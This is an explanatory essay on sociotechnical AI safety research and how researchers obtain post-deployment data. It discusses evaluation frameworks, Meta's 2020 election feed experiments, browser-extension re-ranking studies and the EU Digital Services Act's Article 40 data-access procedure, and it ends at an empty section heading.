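# Cooperation with government and industry in sociotechnical AI safety research

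## What sociotechnical AI safety research is and what it needs from others

Sociotechnical AI safety research is the study of how AI systems cause or prevent harm once people, organisations and markets use them. Its researchers treat a system's safety as dependent on its users, institutions and setting as well as the technology, whereas purely technical safety researchers examine the model and its components. Sociotechnical researchers work on chatbots, hiring software, medical tools, automated vehicles and recommender systems, which select and rank what each user of a platform sees.

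An everyday example is a chatbot that passes every laboratory test. Before release, its developer asks it thousands of questions, and it refuses the dangerous ones and answers the others politely and accurately. After release, a small share of users talk to it for hours every night. Some of them see less of their friends, or come to prefer its encouragement to the advice of people who know them. No single reply would fail a test, because the harm builds up over months and depends on who the user is. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) note that some effects appear only over time, and they call for studies that follow people for long periods. They cite a hypothesis that isolation from overuse of a technology appears after frequent exposure, and in the hours between sessions.

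To find out how often this happens, and to whom, a researcher would need months of conversation records and some measure of each user's state of mind before and after. The developer has the records, and only the developer can change how its product behaves for half of its users. If a clinic offers the chatbot to patients, the clinic is the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work) and may hold the health records. Data on how a system behaves and affects people once it is in use is called post-deployment evidence. Outsiders get it if a company shares it, if the law requires the company to share it, or if users hand over their own data.

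### Origins of the field

Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces the word "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute, which a group of British sociologists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. The owner of a large coal mine had brought in machinery that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gain. The Tavistock researchers observed and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had worked their own tunnels and been paid by weight. The machines broke up these teams and merged everyone's output into one anonymous figure. The researchers concluded that the machinery and the miners' social structures formed a single "socio-technical system". The mine owner was their client, so they had access to the workplace, whereas researchers who study commercial AI seldom start with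 such a client or such access.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. At the time, large AI companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, because a model's risks depend on the broader systems around it.

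In November of the same year, a workshop at Stanford brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records an early complaint about access. Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the chatbot's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their approval, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI listed several untested assumptions in this procedure, for example that a person's preferences stay the same across time and context. He pointed out that outsiders cannot check these assumptions because most reward models are proprietary.

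Researchers disagree about where the field ends. Chen and Metcalf complain that governments and companies use "sociotechnical" loosely or leave it undefined, and they insist that the word names an empirical method and is not a synonym for "ethical". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety already covers every effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems, so work on bias or misinformation needs no separate heading. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the sociotechnical idea to research itself. It argues that claims about a system's safety rest on a record of artefacts and disclosures, which independent reviewers, funders and affected communities should be able to inspect. On either of the last two views, many safety researchers have a stake in what companies disclose.

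### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, developed the field's most usable framework. They drew on safety engineering, where engineers had learned that checking each component of a complex system separately misses failures that arise from how components and people interact. The framework has three layers, which they illustrate with the example of misinformation.

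The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. Here evaluators measure how often the system produces false statements, using benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), human ratings or adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke failures. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it, the setting, and whether the product labels synthetic content, so evaluators run behavioural experiments and user studies or monitor real use. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. False output may reduce trust in shared media, depending partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. At this layer, evaluators use pilot studies, staged releases, impact assessments and forecasts.

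The layers have no fixed order, and researchers can work on all of them at once. But when Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to 10 October 2023, they found that most assessed the capability layer and that evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare.

They also considered who should do each kind of evaluation. Developers bear the main responsibility for evaluating capabilities, and the companies that build applications on top of a model are best placed to study human interaction. Governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to evaluate systemic impact, but they would want data on how consumers use a system, which only the application companies may have.

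### What the leading institutions publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to measure the imbalance. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They used a keyword filter and then an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a language model to sort these into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Corporate safety work clustered in two categories, alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation, most of it before release.

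Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts for high-stakes areas of deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. After adjustment for authorship, they found 67 corporate and 217 academic papers, which made up 4% of all 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI and 6% of all 3,578 academic ones. Only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with behavioural matters such as persuasion or sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. They found none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

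These figures are rough. The search would miss a paper on loneliness among chatbot users if its abstract contained none of the listed words, and it would include a paper that mentioned hospitals only in passing. Strauss and colleagues name different OpenAI models as the classifier in different parts of their paper. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, they lacked 92 abstracts, and they left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model. Even if the search missed half of the relevant papers, work on deployment would still be a small part of the published research.

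It is harder to say why. A count of papers misses any research on harmful use that companies do not publish, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind might be holding back research for competitive reasons. They argue that a company's detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which create legal liability, so the firms with the fullest data have the least reason to publish from it. That is plausible for the corporate share, but it does not by itself explain why the academic share is nearly as low. Academics may lack access to company data, and they may also prefer other topics. Company research has also changed since March 2025. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) observes that the large developers concentrated on the abilities and behaviour of models until very recently, and cites newer company papers on how real users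 engage with AI.

### A research agenda, sorted by need

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of what sociotechnical researchers want to do. It grew out of conversations in 2023, mostly at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The fourteen authors wrote it up in 2024 and posted it on the social science repository SSRN in March 2025. They left out proposals that few participants supported or that involved no new research, such as founding public institutions. They say the list is not exhaustive and leans towards the concerns of people already in AI safety.

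The agenda has fifteen directions: seven on governance, five on understanding AI systems and three on social effects. The table groups them by what a researcher must obtain from someone else, which Curtis and colleagues do not do. Most directions have one main need, and the table lists each direction once, under that need, although several have more than one.

| Main need from outside | Directions in the agenda | What researchers can do without it |
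|---|---|---|
| Company data | Measure the impact of AI in social media and language models; study AI accidents in their social context | Survey users; work from public incident databases |
| Access to models | Evaluate reward models; improve interpretability; develop evaluation frameworks | Probe released chatbots; study models whose developers publish the weights |
| A real deployment | Build tools against polarisation; keep the influence of AI systems free of manipulation | Build prototypes; define manipulation |
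| Public money and computing | Run experiments on deliberation; design systems that humans can review part by part | Run small trials; build minimal prototypes |
| Legal permission | Support whistleblowers in AI companies | Compare existing whistleblower laws |
| Power to act on the result | Require feedback from affected groups before release; design transnational governance | Draft and simulate procedures |
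| Little | Aggregate people's preferences; design liability rules; improve public understanding | Nearly all of it |

Research on accidents shows the clearest need for company data. Curtis and colleagues want investigations to examine how the parts of a system interact, as well as which part failed. For example, a recommender system and its users can push each other towards worse content even though neither looks defective alone. Such interactions are hard to investigate unless someone was already monitoring the system, so researchers depend on the deployer having kept logs.

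The agenda includes one way to measure AI's impact on users without company data. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California surveys a representative sample of Americans about their good and bad experiences on each platform. Companies report how much content breaks their rules, but much of what users experience as harmful breaks no rule, so the survey captures harms that the published company figures omit. The centre has extended the method to chatbots. Roughly 10% of Americans reported using language models in spring 2023 and 18% that autumn; few reported harm, and few used the models for companionship or mental health. However, a survey cannot establish what the system actually showed or said to each respondent.

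How much access to a model researchers need depends on the work. Anyone with an account can attack a closed chatbot and find a prompt that makes it misbehave. Curtis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can attack a private reward model this way, although the company may reuse it to train further systems. Interpretability research, which traces a model's outputs to its internal workings, needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers can develop the methods on models with public weights, but they can't know whether a finding holds for a particular commercial model until someone checks that model.

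In the governance part of the agenda, authority is often scarce. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. Valenzuela and Harding report that the two performed equally well and that the model with the public's rules showed slightly less bias on one benchmark. An outside group could have organised the vote and, with an open model, done the training, but only a developer can decide that its product will follow the outcome. Curtis and colleagues warn of "democracy washing", consultation without consequences, and ask that deliberative bodies receive real power over decisions. At the Stanford workshop, participants discussing a related Google DeepMind project doubted whether private companies should lead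 such processes.

Whistleblowing has its own row because non-disclosure agreements cover much of the work inside AI companies, and an employee may want to disclose a serious risk even when no law has been broken. Researchers can establish which protections potential whistleblowers would rely on, but legislators have to grant them.

The last row deserves as much attention as the first. Legal scholars can study how existing law applies to AI using public statutes and court decisions. Social choice theorists can work out how to combine conflicting preferences without any company's help. Teaching materials about AI need a budget and an audience. Curtis and colleagues claim only that the work will depend on cooperation across sectors "in some cases." A research direction can also span more than one row. For example, part of the liability research needs company data because it relies on audit logs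 to establish who caused a harm.

Some needs have emerged since. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) proposes studying how organisations manage risk, using site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, as a precedent. In that discipline, leaders can usually override a safety decision, but doing so is deliberately made difficult and they must account for it afterwards. To learn whether AI companies work this way, researchers would need access to their internal safety practices, which may be trade secrets.

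Lack of money is a more ordinary obstacle than lack of access to company data, and perhaps a bigger one. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Asked what had kept them from research with human participants, respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. One interviewee had lost a major grant and with it a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. These figures come from two individuals doing very different kinds of work. The questionnaire had no item on access to company data, so its results cannot show whether money or data is the tighter constraint. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and most respondents worked in academia. Even with full access to company records, researchers would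 still need funding for work such as following chatbot users for a year.

### Policy instruments and four questions

Five kinds of policy come up repeatedly as ways to give researchers what they lack: duties to provide access, duties to report, legal protection, public funding and public institutes.

The most direct measure is a law that requires companies to give access to any researcher who qualifies. Without one, researchers rely on voluntary access, which a company can withdraw. Meta's experiments around the 2020 US election relied on voluntary access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, creates a legal right of access for vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved to receive non-public platform data. Their research must concern systemic risks, which are the society-wide risks of very large services, for example to elections, minors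 or mental well-being. Research on chatbots and mental health also depends on either voluntary or legally required access, in this case to conversation records.

Reporting duties make companies produce evidence whether or not a researcher asks for it. An incident report is a structured account of a harm or near-harm involving an AI system, sent to an authority or a public database. Crash reports for automated vehicles are the established model, and the AI agent incidents of 2026 raised the question of how far that model applies to AI agents. A rule can also require a test and the publication of its results. New York does this with the bias audit, which tests whether hiring software produces different outcomes for different groups of people. Singapore ran a pilot scheme to test AI systems where they are used.

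A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspension. It matters most to independent evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the developer that test its systems. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with staff-like access. Some proposals would have the state license or designate independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against stated criteria.

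Governments pay for participants, staff and computing in research that others carry out. This support can end, as it did when grants were cancelled in the United States.

A public institute is a state body that does its own research and has money, expertise and standing. The leading example is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The United States also set up an institute, which it has since changed.

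Strauss and colleagues propose that companies with high-risk applications provide privacy-protected feeds of event logs and system records. Verified academics could draw limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators would keep the power to compel disclosure. Their model is American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions, protects those who report in good faith and punishes failure to report. They argue that the software for such feeds largely exists. However, differential privacy, the technique they name for the event logs, adds statistical noise so that no one can identify an individual. That noise hides small groups first, including the few heavy users in the chatbot example.

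Asking the same four questions about each case makes it easier to compare instruments. The first is what the researchers lacked, because a right to data does not make up for a lack of money. The second is who held what they needed, because a duty on developers does not cover a log that a hospital keeps. The third is how the researchers obtained it. They may get the same file through a statute, a contract or a favour, but on different terms, and Strauss and colleagues observe that companies in academic partnerships typically reserve the right to approve publication. The fourth is what the researchers could have learned without it.

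The last question is the easiest to skip, because a finished study that used company data looks as if it needed that data. For the chatbot, outside researchers could recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to chatbots with different manners, and track their moods for several months. That would show whether a chatbot's manner can make some people lonelier, but not how many of the product's actual users it makes lonelier. The researchers would have to get that number from the company.

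## Experiments run with a platform's consent: Meta and the 2020 US election

Researchers who study the recommender systems behind social media feeds faced the same problem years before it arose with chatbots. A person's feed depends on the accounts she follows, what she clicked before and how the platform ranks posts. People with strong political views also seek out posts that agree with them. If users with partisan feeds are more hostile to the other party, their feeds may have caused that hostility or resulted from it.

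An experiment can separate the two. The researcher picks some users at random, changes how their feeds rank posts, leaves everyone else's alone and compares the groups some weeks later. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average. The researcher also needs a log of what each person saw, since people report their own media use inaccurately. As with the chatbot, the company controls both the software and the log. Outsiders can show volunteers an imitation feed, but Nyhan, Settle and colleagues point out in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) that most such experiments are brief and use simulated content, which makes it hard to know whether their results hold in ordinary life.

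Their own paper came out of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which Meta altered the feeds of consenting users for a team that included outside academics. A central question was whether the platforms increase affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

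### Who controlled what

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the project in August 2020 (Facebook, 2020). Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose the 15 other academics themselves. Both already chaired committees of Social Science One, an organisation through which Facebook shared data with researchers. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys, and its ethics board approved the study. Facebook expected between 200,000 and 400,000 American adults to take part.

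Facebook could review each paper before publication and remove confidential or personally identifying information, but it promised not to reject any paper. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that readers could check whether they had reported every planned test. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the lead academic authors also had the final say over the analysis plan and the text.

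The academics did not, however, hold the raw records of individual users. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, Meta's staff wrote the code that turned platform records into usable data, the academics reviewed and approved that code, and both teams analysed the output. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison whom Facebook had invited to observe the project, explained why the academics lacked the raw data in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them a salary and access to raw data. Meta paid for this study, but the academics took no money from the company, to protect their credibility, and so did not get that access. They could check code and watch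 over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. An archive at the University of Michigan now holds de-identified data, which other academics can apply to use for research on elections or to check the findings.

### The experiments and their results

Nyhan and colleagues first measured what users saw on Facebook and who it came from, which no outsider could have done. They used data on all American adults who had opened Facebook in the previous month, and an internal Facebook classifier that estimated each user's political leaning. The median user received 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Explicitly political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed.

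The experiment then tested whether like-minded content affected users' political attitudes and beliefs. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 users. For a random half, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded sources lower in the feed, which cut its share to 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group. In surveys after the election, Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they are very unlikely to have missed a moderate effect.

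Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, gave some users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others with the standard algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content, but 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

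In a companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months. CSMaP, Tucker's research centre at New York University, reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that this cut political news in those feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, and their polarisation did not change significantly.

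In the fourth experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2024) recruited roughly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, and paid a random subset to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The Facebook sample was more than ten times larger than in any earlier deactivation study. Deactivation slightly reduced political participation, mainly online, and its effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero.

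Social media may still affect polarisation despite these results. Nyhan and colleagues note that their design could not measure the cumulative effect of years of earlier use, and that attitudes may be especially hard to shift during a heated presidential campaign. For ethical reasons they only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and increasing it might have done more harm than reducing it did good. The experiments are evidence against the idea that a platform could reduce polarisation among its users within three months by showing them fewer like-minded sources or by switching off the algorithm.

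Meta drew a broader conclusion from the experiments. Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote that they added to growing evidence that key features of the company's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Some of the academics publicly disagreed with Meta's account. Wagner told Hendrix that parts of the statement went beyond what the papers showed, and that no serious researcher had called social media the sole cause. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers appeared, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected.

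### Independence by permission

Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts, emails and reviews. In "Independence by Permission", published in *Science* in 2023, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other collaborations should copy the arrangement, because the academics had been independent only as far as Meta allowed.

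He also reports that several academics initially wanted to design new ways of ranking posts and test whether these reduced polarisation. Meta would not allow experiments that required new engineering, so the team could test a chronological feed but not new ranking methods. For anyone who wants to know how to build a safer recommender system, that refusal mattered more than any of the contract's publication terms.

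Other limits were harder to see. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One academic team asked for individual-level data on who follows whom, and Meta declined. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have had network data, since another team on the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He was also cautious in judging the order of publication. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the papers on the feed experiments first, and they had expected those experiments to show the smallest effects. But those papers were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order.

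Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) replies that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account partly supports this, since the academics made the final choice in disputes over method and he saw no sign that Meta's staff held back advice. His criticism therefore gives little reason to doubt the published figures, but more reason to ask what the same team would have studied if it could have used the platform freely.

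Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, doubts that even that would be enough. He regards the project as the best work of its kind, but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments, so precise estimates from 2020 may be of little use for understanding later years. He wants regulators to make platforms measure and disclose their own effects. That would produce evidence faster, but each company would be measuring itself and would have the most to lose from the result.

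### The emergency changes of 2020

Munger's worry about changing platforms also applies within the study period, because Meta made temporary "break glass" changes to its ranking around the 2020 election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these changes affected the comparison between the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

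Guess and colleagues found that people with the standard algorithm saw less content from untrustworthy sources than people with the chronological feed. The objection is that emergency settings may have suppressed such sources in the standard feed, making the gap between the two feeds wider than it would have been in an ordinary month. A reader could then credit Facebook's normal ranking with a benefit that came from a temporary measure.

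Random assignment solves part of this problem. Both groups lived through the same weeks of the same election, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the chronological feed's effect at that time, though not of its effect compared with normal ranking. The finding on attitudes has the same limit, because users who gave up an algorithmic feed with unusually little harmful material may have had less to gain than users at other times. The experiment on like-minded sources is less affected, since both of its groups kept an algorithmic feed, but the emergency measures may still have left less harmful material for the treatment to remove.

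A full record of what Meta changed, and when, would help settle how much this matters. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* criticizes Meta for deciding when and to whom it discloses such measures, and notes that the company did not agree to a research partnership for the 2024 election. The obvious way to test the objection is to repeat the experiments under ordinary conditions, which would again need Meta's consent.

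### Re-ranking a feed from the outside

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed what people saw on X without the company's help. Their study weakened the claim that only platforms can run such experiments. They wrote a browser extension, an add-on program that can alter a web page before it appears. When a participant opened the main feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. The server moved posts that expressed at least four of them and returned the reordered feed, which caused a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

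The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes two parallel experiments with 1,256 participants, who used X for ten days in the summer of 2024. The researchers did not change the participants' feeds for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, they then pushed the hostile posts far down the feeds of a random treatment group, which cut exposure by 91.2% compared with the control group. Afterwards the treatment group rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on the thermometer. In the other experiment, with 529 people, a treatment group that saw more of the hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

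That comparison makes the effects sound more certain than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. Most participants noticed no change to their feed, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

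A week-long experiment on X shifted people's feelings and a three-month one on Facebook did not, but the two demoted different kinds of posts. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts on Facebook according to who had shared them, and uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, a drop of about one post a day. Piccardi and colleagues demoted posts on X according to what they expressed, on average 85 a day per person, and recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The two results are compatible if hostile posts polarise people and like-minded sources, most of whose posts are about other things, do not. The 2020 team could not try an intervention like the one on X because Meta refused to test new kinds of ranking.

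The extension has its own limits. It worked only in two desktop browsers, but many people use social media mainly on their phones. On one of the two recruitment services, 4,293 people started the screening and 1,753 installed the extension and opened X; most of the others had an unsupported device or browser. The researchers could reorder the posts that X sent but could not access the full set from which X chose them, so to increase exposure to hostile posts they had to take some from other participants' feeds. They also could not describe what all American users see, as Nyhan and colleagues did with Facebook's records. With a sample about a twentieth the size of the Facebook one, they could detect effects of around two degrees but would have missed much smaller ones.

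These limits are tolerable for many questions. Participants received $20 each for completing the study, or about $25,000 in all, which a university grant can cover. The method also works across platforms, as another team has used an extension to re-rank feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Deactivation experiments don't even need an extension, because users can close their own accounts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation experiment from the 2022 French presidential election, outside the Meta project. Pooling its results with those of earlier studies, the paper estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations.

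Tucker, who had co-led the academic side of the Meta study, reviews the new method with Allen in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025). They observe that real-world experiments on platform features have generally required the platform's collaboration, which companies rarely give. With the extension, researchers can change the order of posts on a desktop screen without that collaboration. They still need it for experiments on phones, on which posts are selected before ranking, or on whole networks of friends.

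### The closure of CrowdTangle

Researchers lost other sources of platform data while this route was opening. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*), and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Researchers and journalists had used CrowdTangle to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which ones spread. It couldn't show what a particular person saw, so it was no substitute for an experiment, but it let outsiders notice developments on the platforms without asking Meta about each case.

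Meta has replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts that researchers must apply to use. Meta provides this access voluntarily, as it did with CrowdTangle.

In a report for a British taskforce on access to platform data, Boutopoulou and colleagues propose three routes that depend less on a company's goodwill. Researchers could collect public posts automatically, protected by a legal safe harbour. Users could donate their own data. For records that neither method reaches, Parliament could create an independent body to pass data from platforms to researchers. The EU has already taken its own statutory approach with the Digital Services Act. The British government has had the power to set up a framework for such access since 2025, but it has yet to decide on the body's governance, funding and technical design.

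Her current example is Meta's agreement in August 2026, subject to court approval, to introduce default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, as part of a settlement over harm to young users. With donated data, researchers could see whether teenagers who keep the limits spend less time on Instagram. But families who keep the limits probably differ from those who switch them off, so a fair test would need Meta to introduce the limits for some randomly chosen teenagers first and share the results.

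## A legal right to platform data: Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

Meta chose to open its records for the 2020 election studies, and in 2024 it declined a similar partnership. The Digital Services Act of 2022 limits that choice for the largest services. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Their owners must assess and reduce the services' systemic risks and pay for independent audits. Article 40 also requires them to give data to researchers. At a meeting in Paris in November 2026, the Commission official Victor Alamercery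 called this a move from voluntary to mandatory sharing, as reported in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers publicly visible data, such as posts, likes and shares. Researchers, including academics and staff of non-profit groups, apply directly to the company. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is open only to vetted researchers, who need a new approval for each project. They can study systemic risks and the measures companies take against those risks, and they need not live in the EU.

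The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data. It gives examples of what researchers can request: users' profiles and networks of contacts, records of what each person saw and did, the data behind recommendations, advertising prices, and changelogs of the systems that moderate content. It also lists the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares their behaviour.

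Several of these items match what the academics in Meta's election project could not get or would have needed afterwards, such as data on who follows whom and a changelog of Meta's emergency measures. However, Article 40(4) only gives a right to data. A researcher can request the results of an A/B test that a company has already run, but the regulation does not allow her to order a new one.

### One application, step by step

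Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether Instagram recommends more posts about extreme dieting to girls who have already looked at a few. She needs records of what individual teenagers saw, and only Meta has them.

To request data from Meta, a researcher opens an account on the European Commission's data access portal and reads Meta's data catalogue, a public description of the data the company holds. In the application, each member of her team must show a link to a university or other research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. She must disclose who funds the work, describe the data she wants, and explain why the project needs them. She must also identify the privacy and security risks and say how her team will limit them. If she could get the data from another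 source, she must explain why that source is inadequate, for example because its data are unreliable.

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for this law. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on applications. For Meta and most other large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The psychologist can apply to the Irish regulator directly or through the Dutch coordinator, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.

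The Irish regulator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) from submission to approve the application or explain a refusal. It can take longer in justified cases, but it must give reasons and set a new date. It may consult independent experts and data protection authorities. If it approves the application, it sends Meta a "reasoned request", a formal demand that specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and the form of access. Meta might have to transfer the data to the university, or the team might have to analyse the data in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which researchers cannot remove data. The regulator publishes a summary of the request on the portal.

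Meta can then ask the regulator to amend its request on the grounds that the company does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. Article 40 gives Meta 15 days to ask and the regulator 15 days to decide.

If Meta disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and mediation can last up to 40 more. Meta pays for the mediation. If the two sides reach no agreement, the regulator's decision stands, although either can go to court at any point.

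Once access begins, Meta must provide the codebooks and other documents the team needs to understand the data. It cannot restrict the team's use of standard analytical tools or demand early deletion of the data unless the reasoned request includes those terms. It must tell the regulator within three working days that it has opened access.

If every stage took its full allotted time, the psychologist would wait about 33 weeks from application to the end of mediation. That figure excludes any extension or lawsuit and the time the regulator gives Meta to prepare the data.

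### The first year

According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), the regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Most were for data from social media platforms on risks such as the spread of illegal content, opaque advertising and AI features.

Four months later, the regulators had approved none of the applications, according to a keynote that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave in Hamburg on 16 September. The media scholar Axel Bruns wrote up the talk as she spoke (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*). By then the standard 80 working days had passed even for an application filed on 19 May, so the regulators must have refused the applications, extended or missed their deadlines, or not yet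 accepted the files as complete. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval, which suggests that incomplete files are part of the explanation.

One published claim contradicts Weller's. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. Weller's statement is more specific because she was speaking about approvals, and AlgorithmWatch may have filed a request without yet receiving any data. Alliancy's account of the November meeting in Paris, where Alamercery explained the scheme to researchers, mentions no approval either.

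By Weller's count, Article 40(4) had produced no research in its first ten and a half months. Some delay is normal when the first decisions set the pattern for later ones, and the Commission held its May meeting with the platforms to help launch the first requests. But a doctoral student or a researcher on a two-year grant cannot plan a study around data that may arrive after the funding ends. Meanwhile, such researchers can use scraping (automatic collection of public posts), data that users donate, or browser extensions. Weller recommends combining these methods with legal access even when it works.

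### Obstacles for applicants

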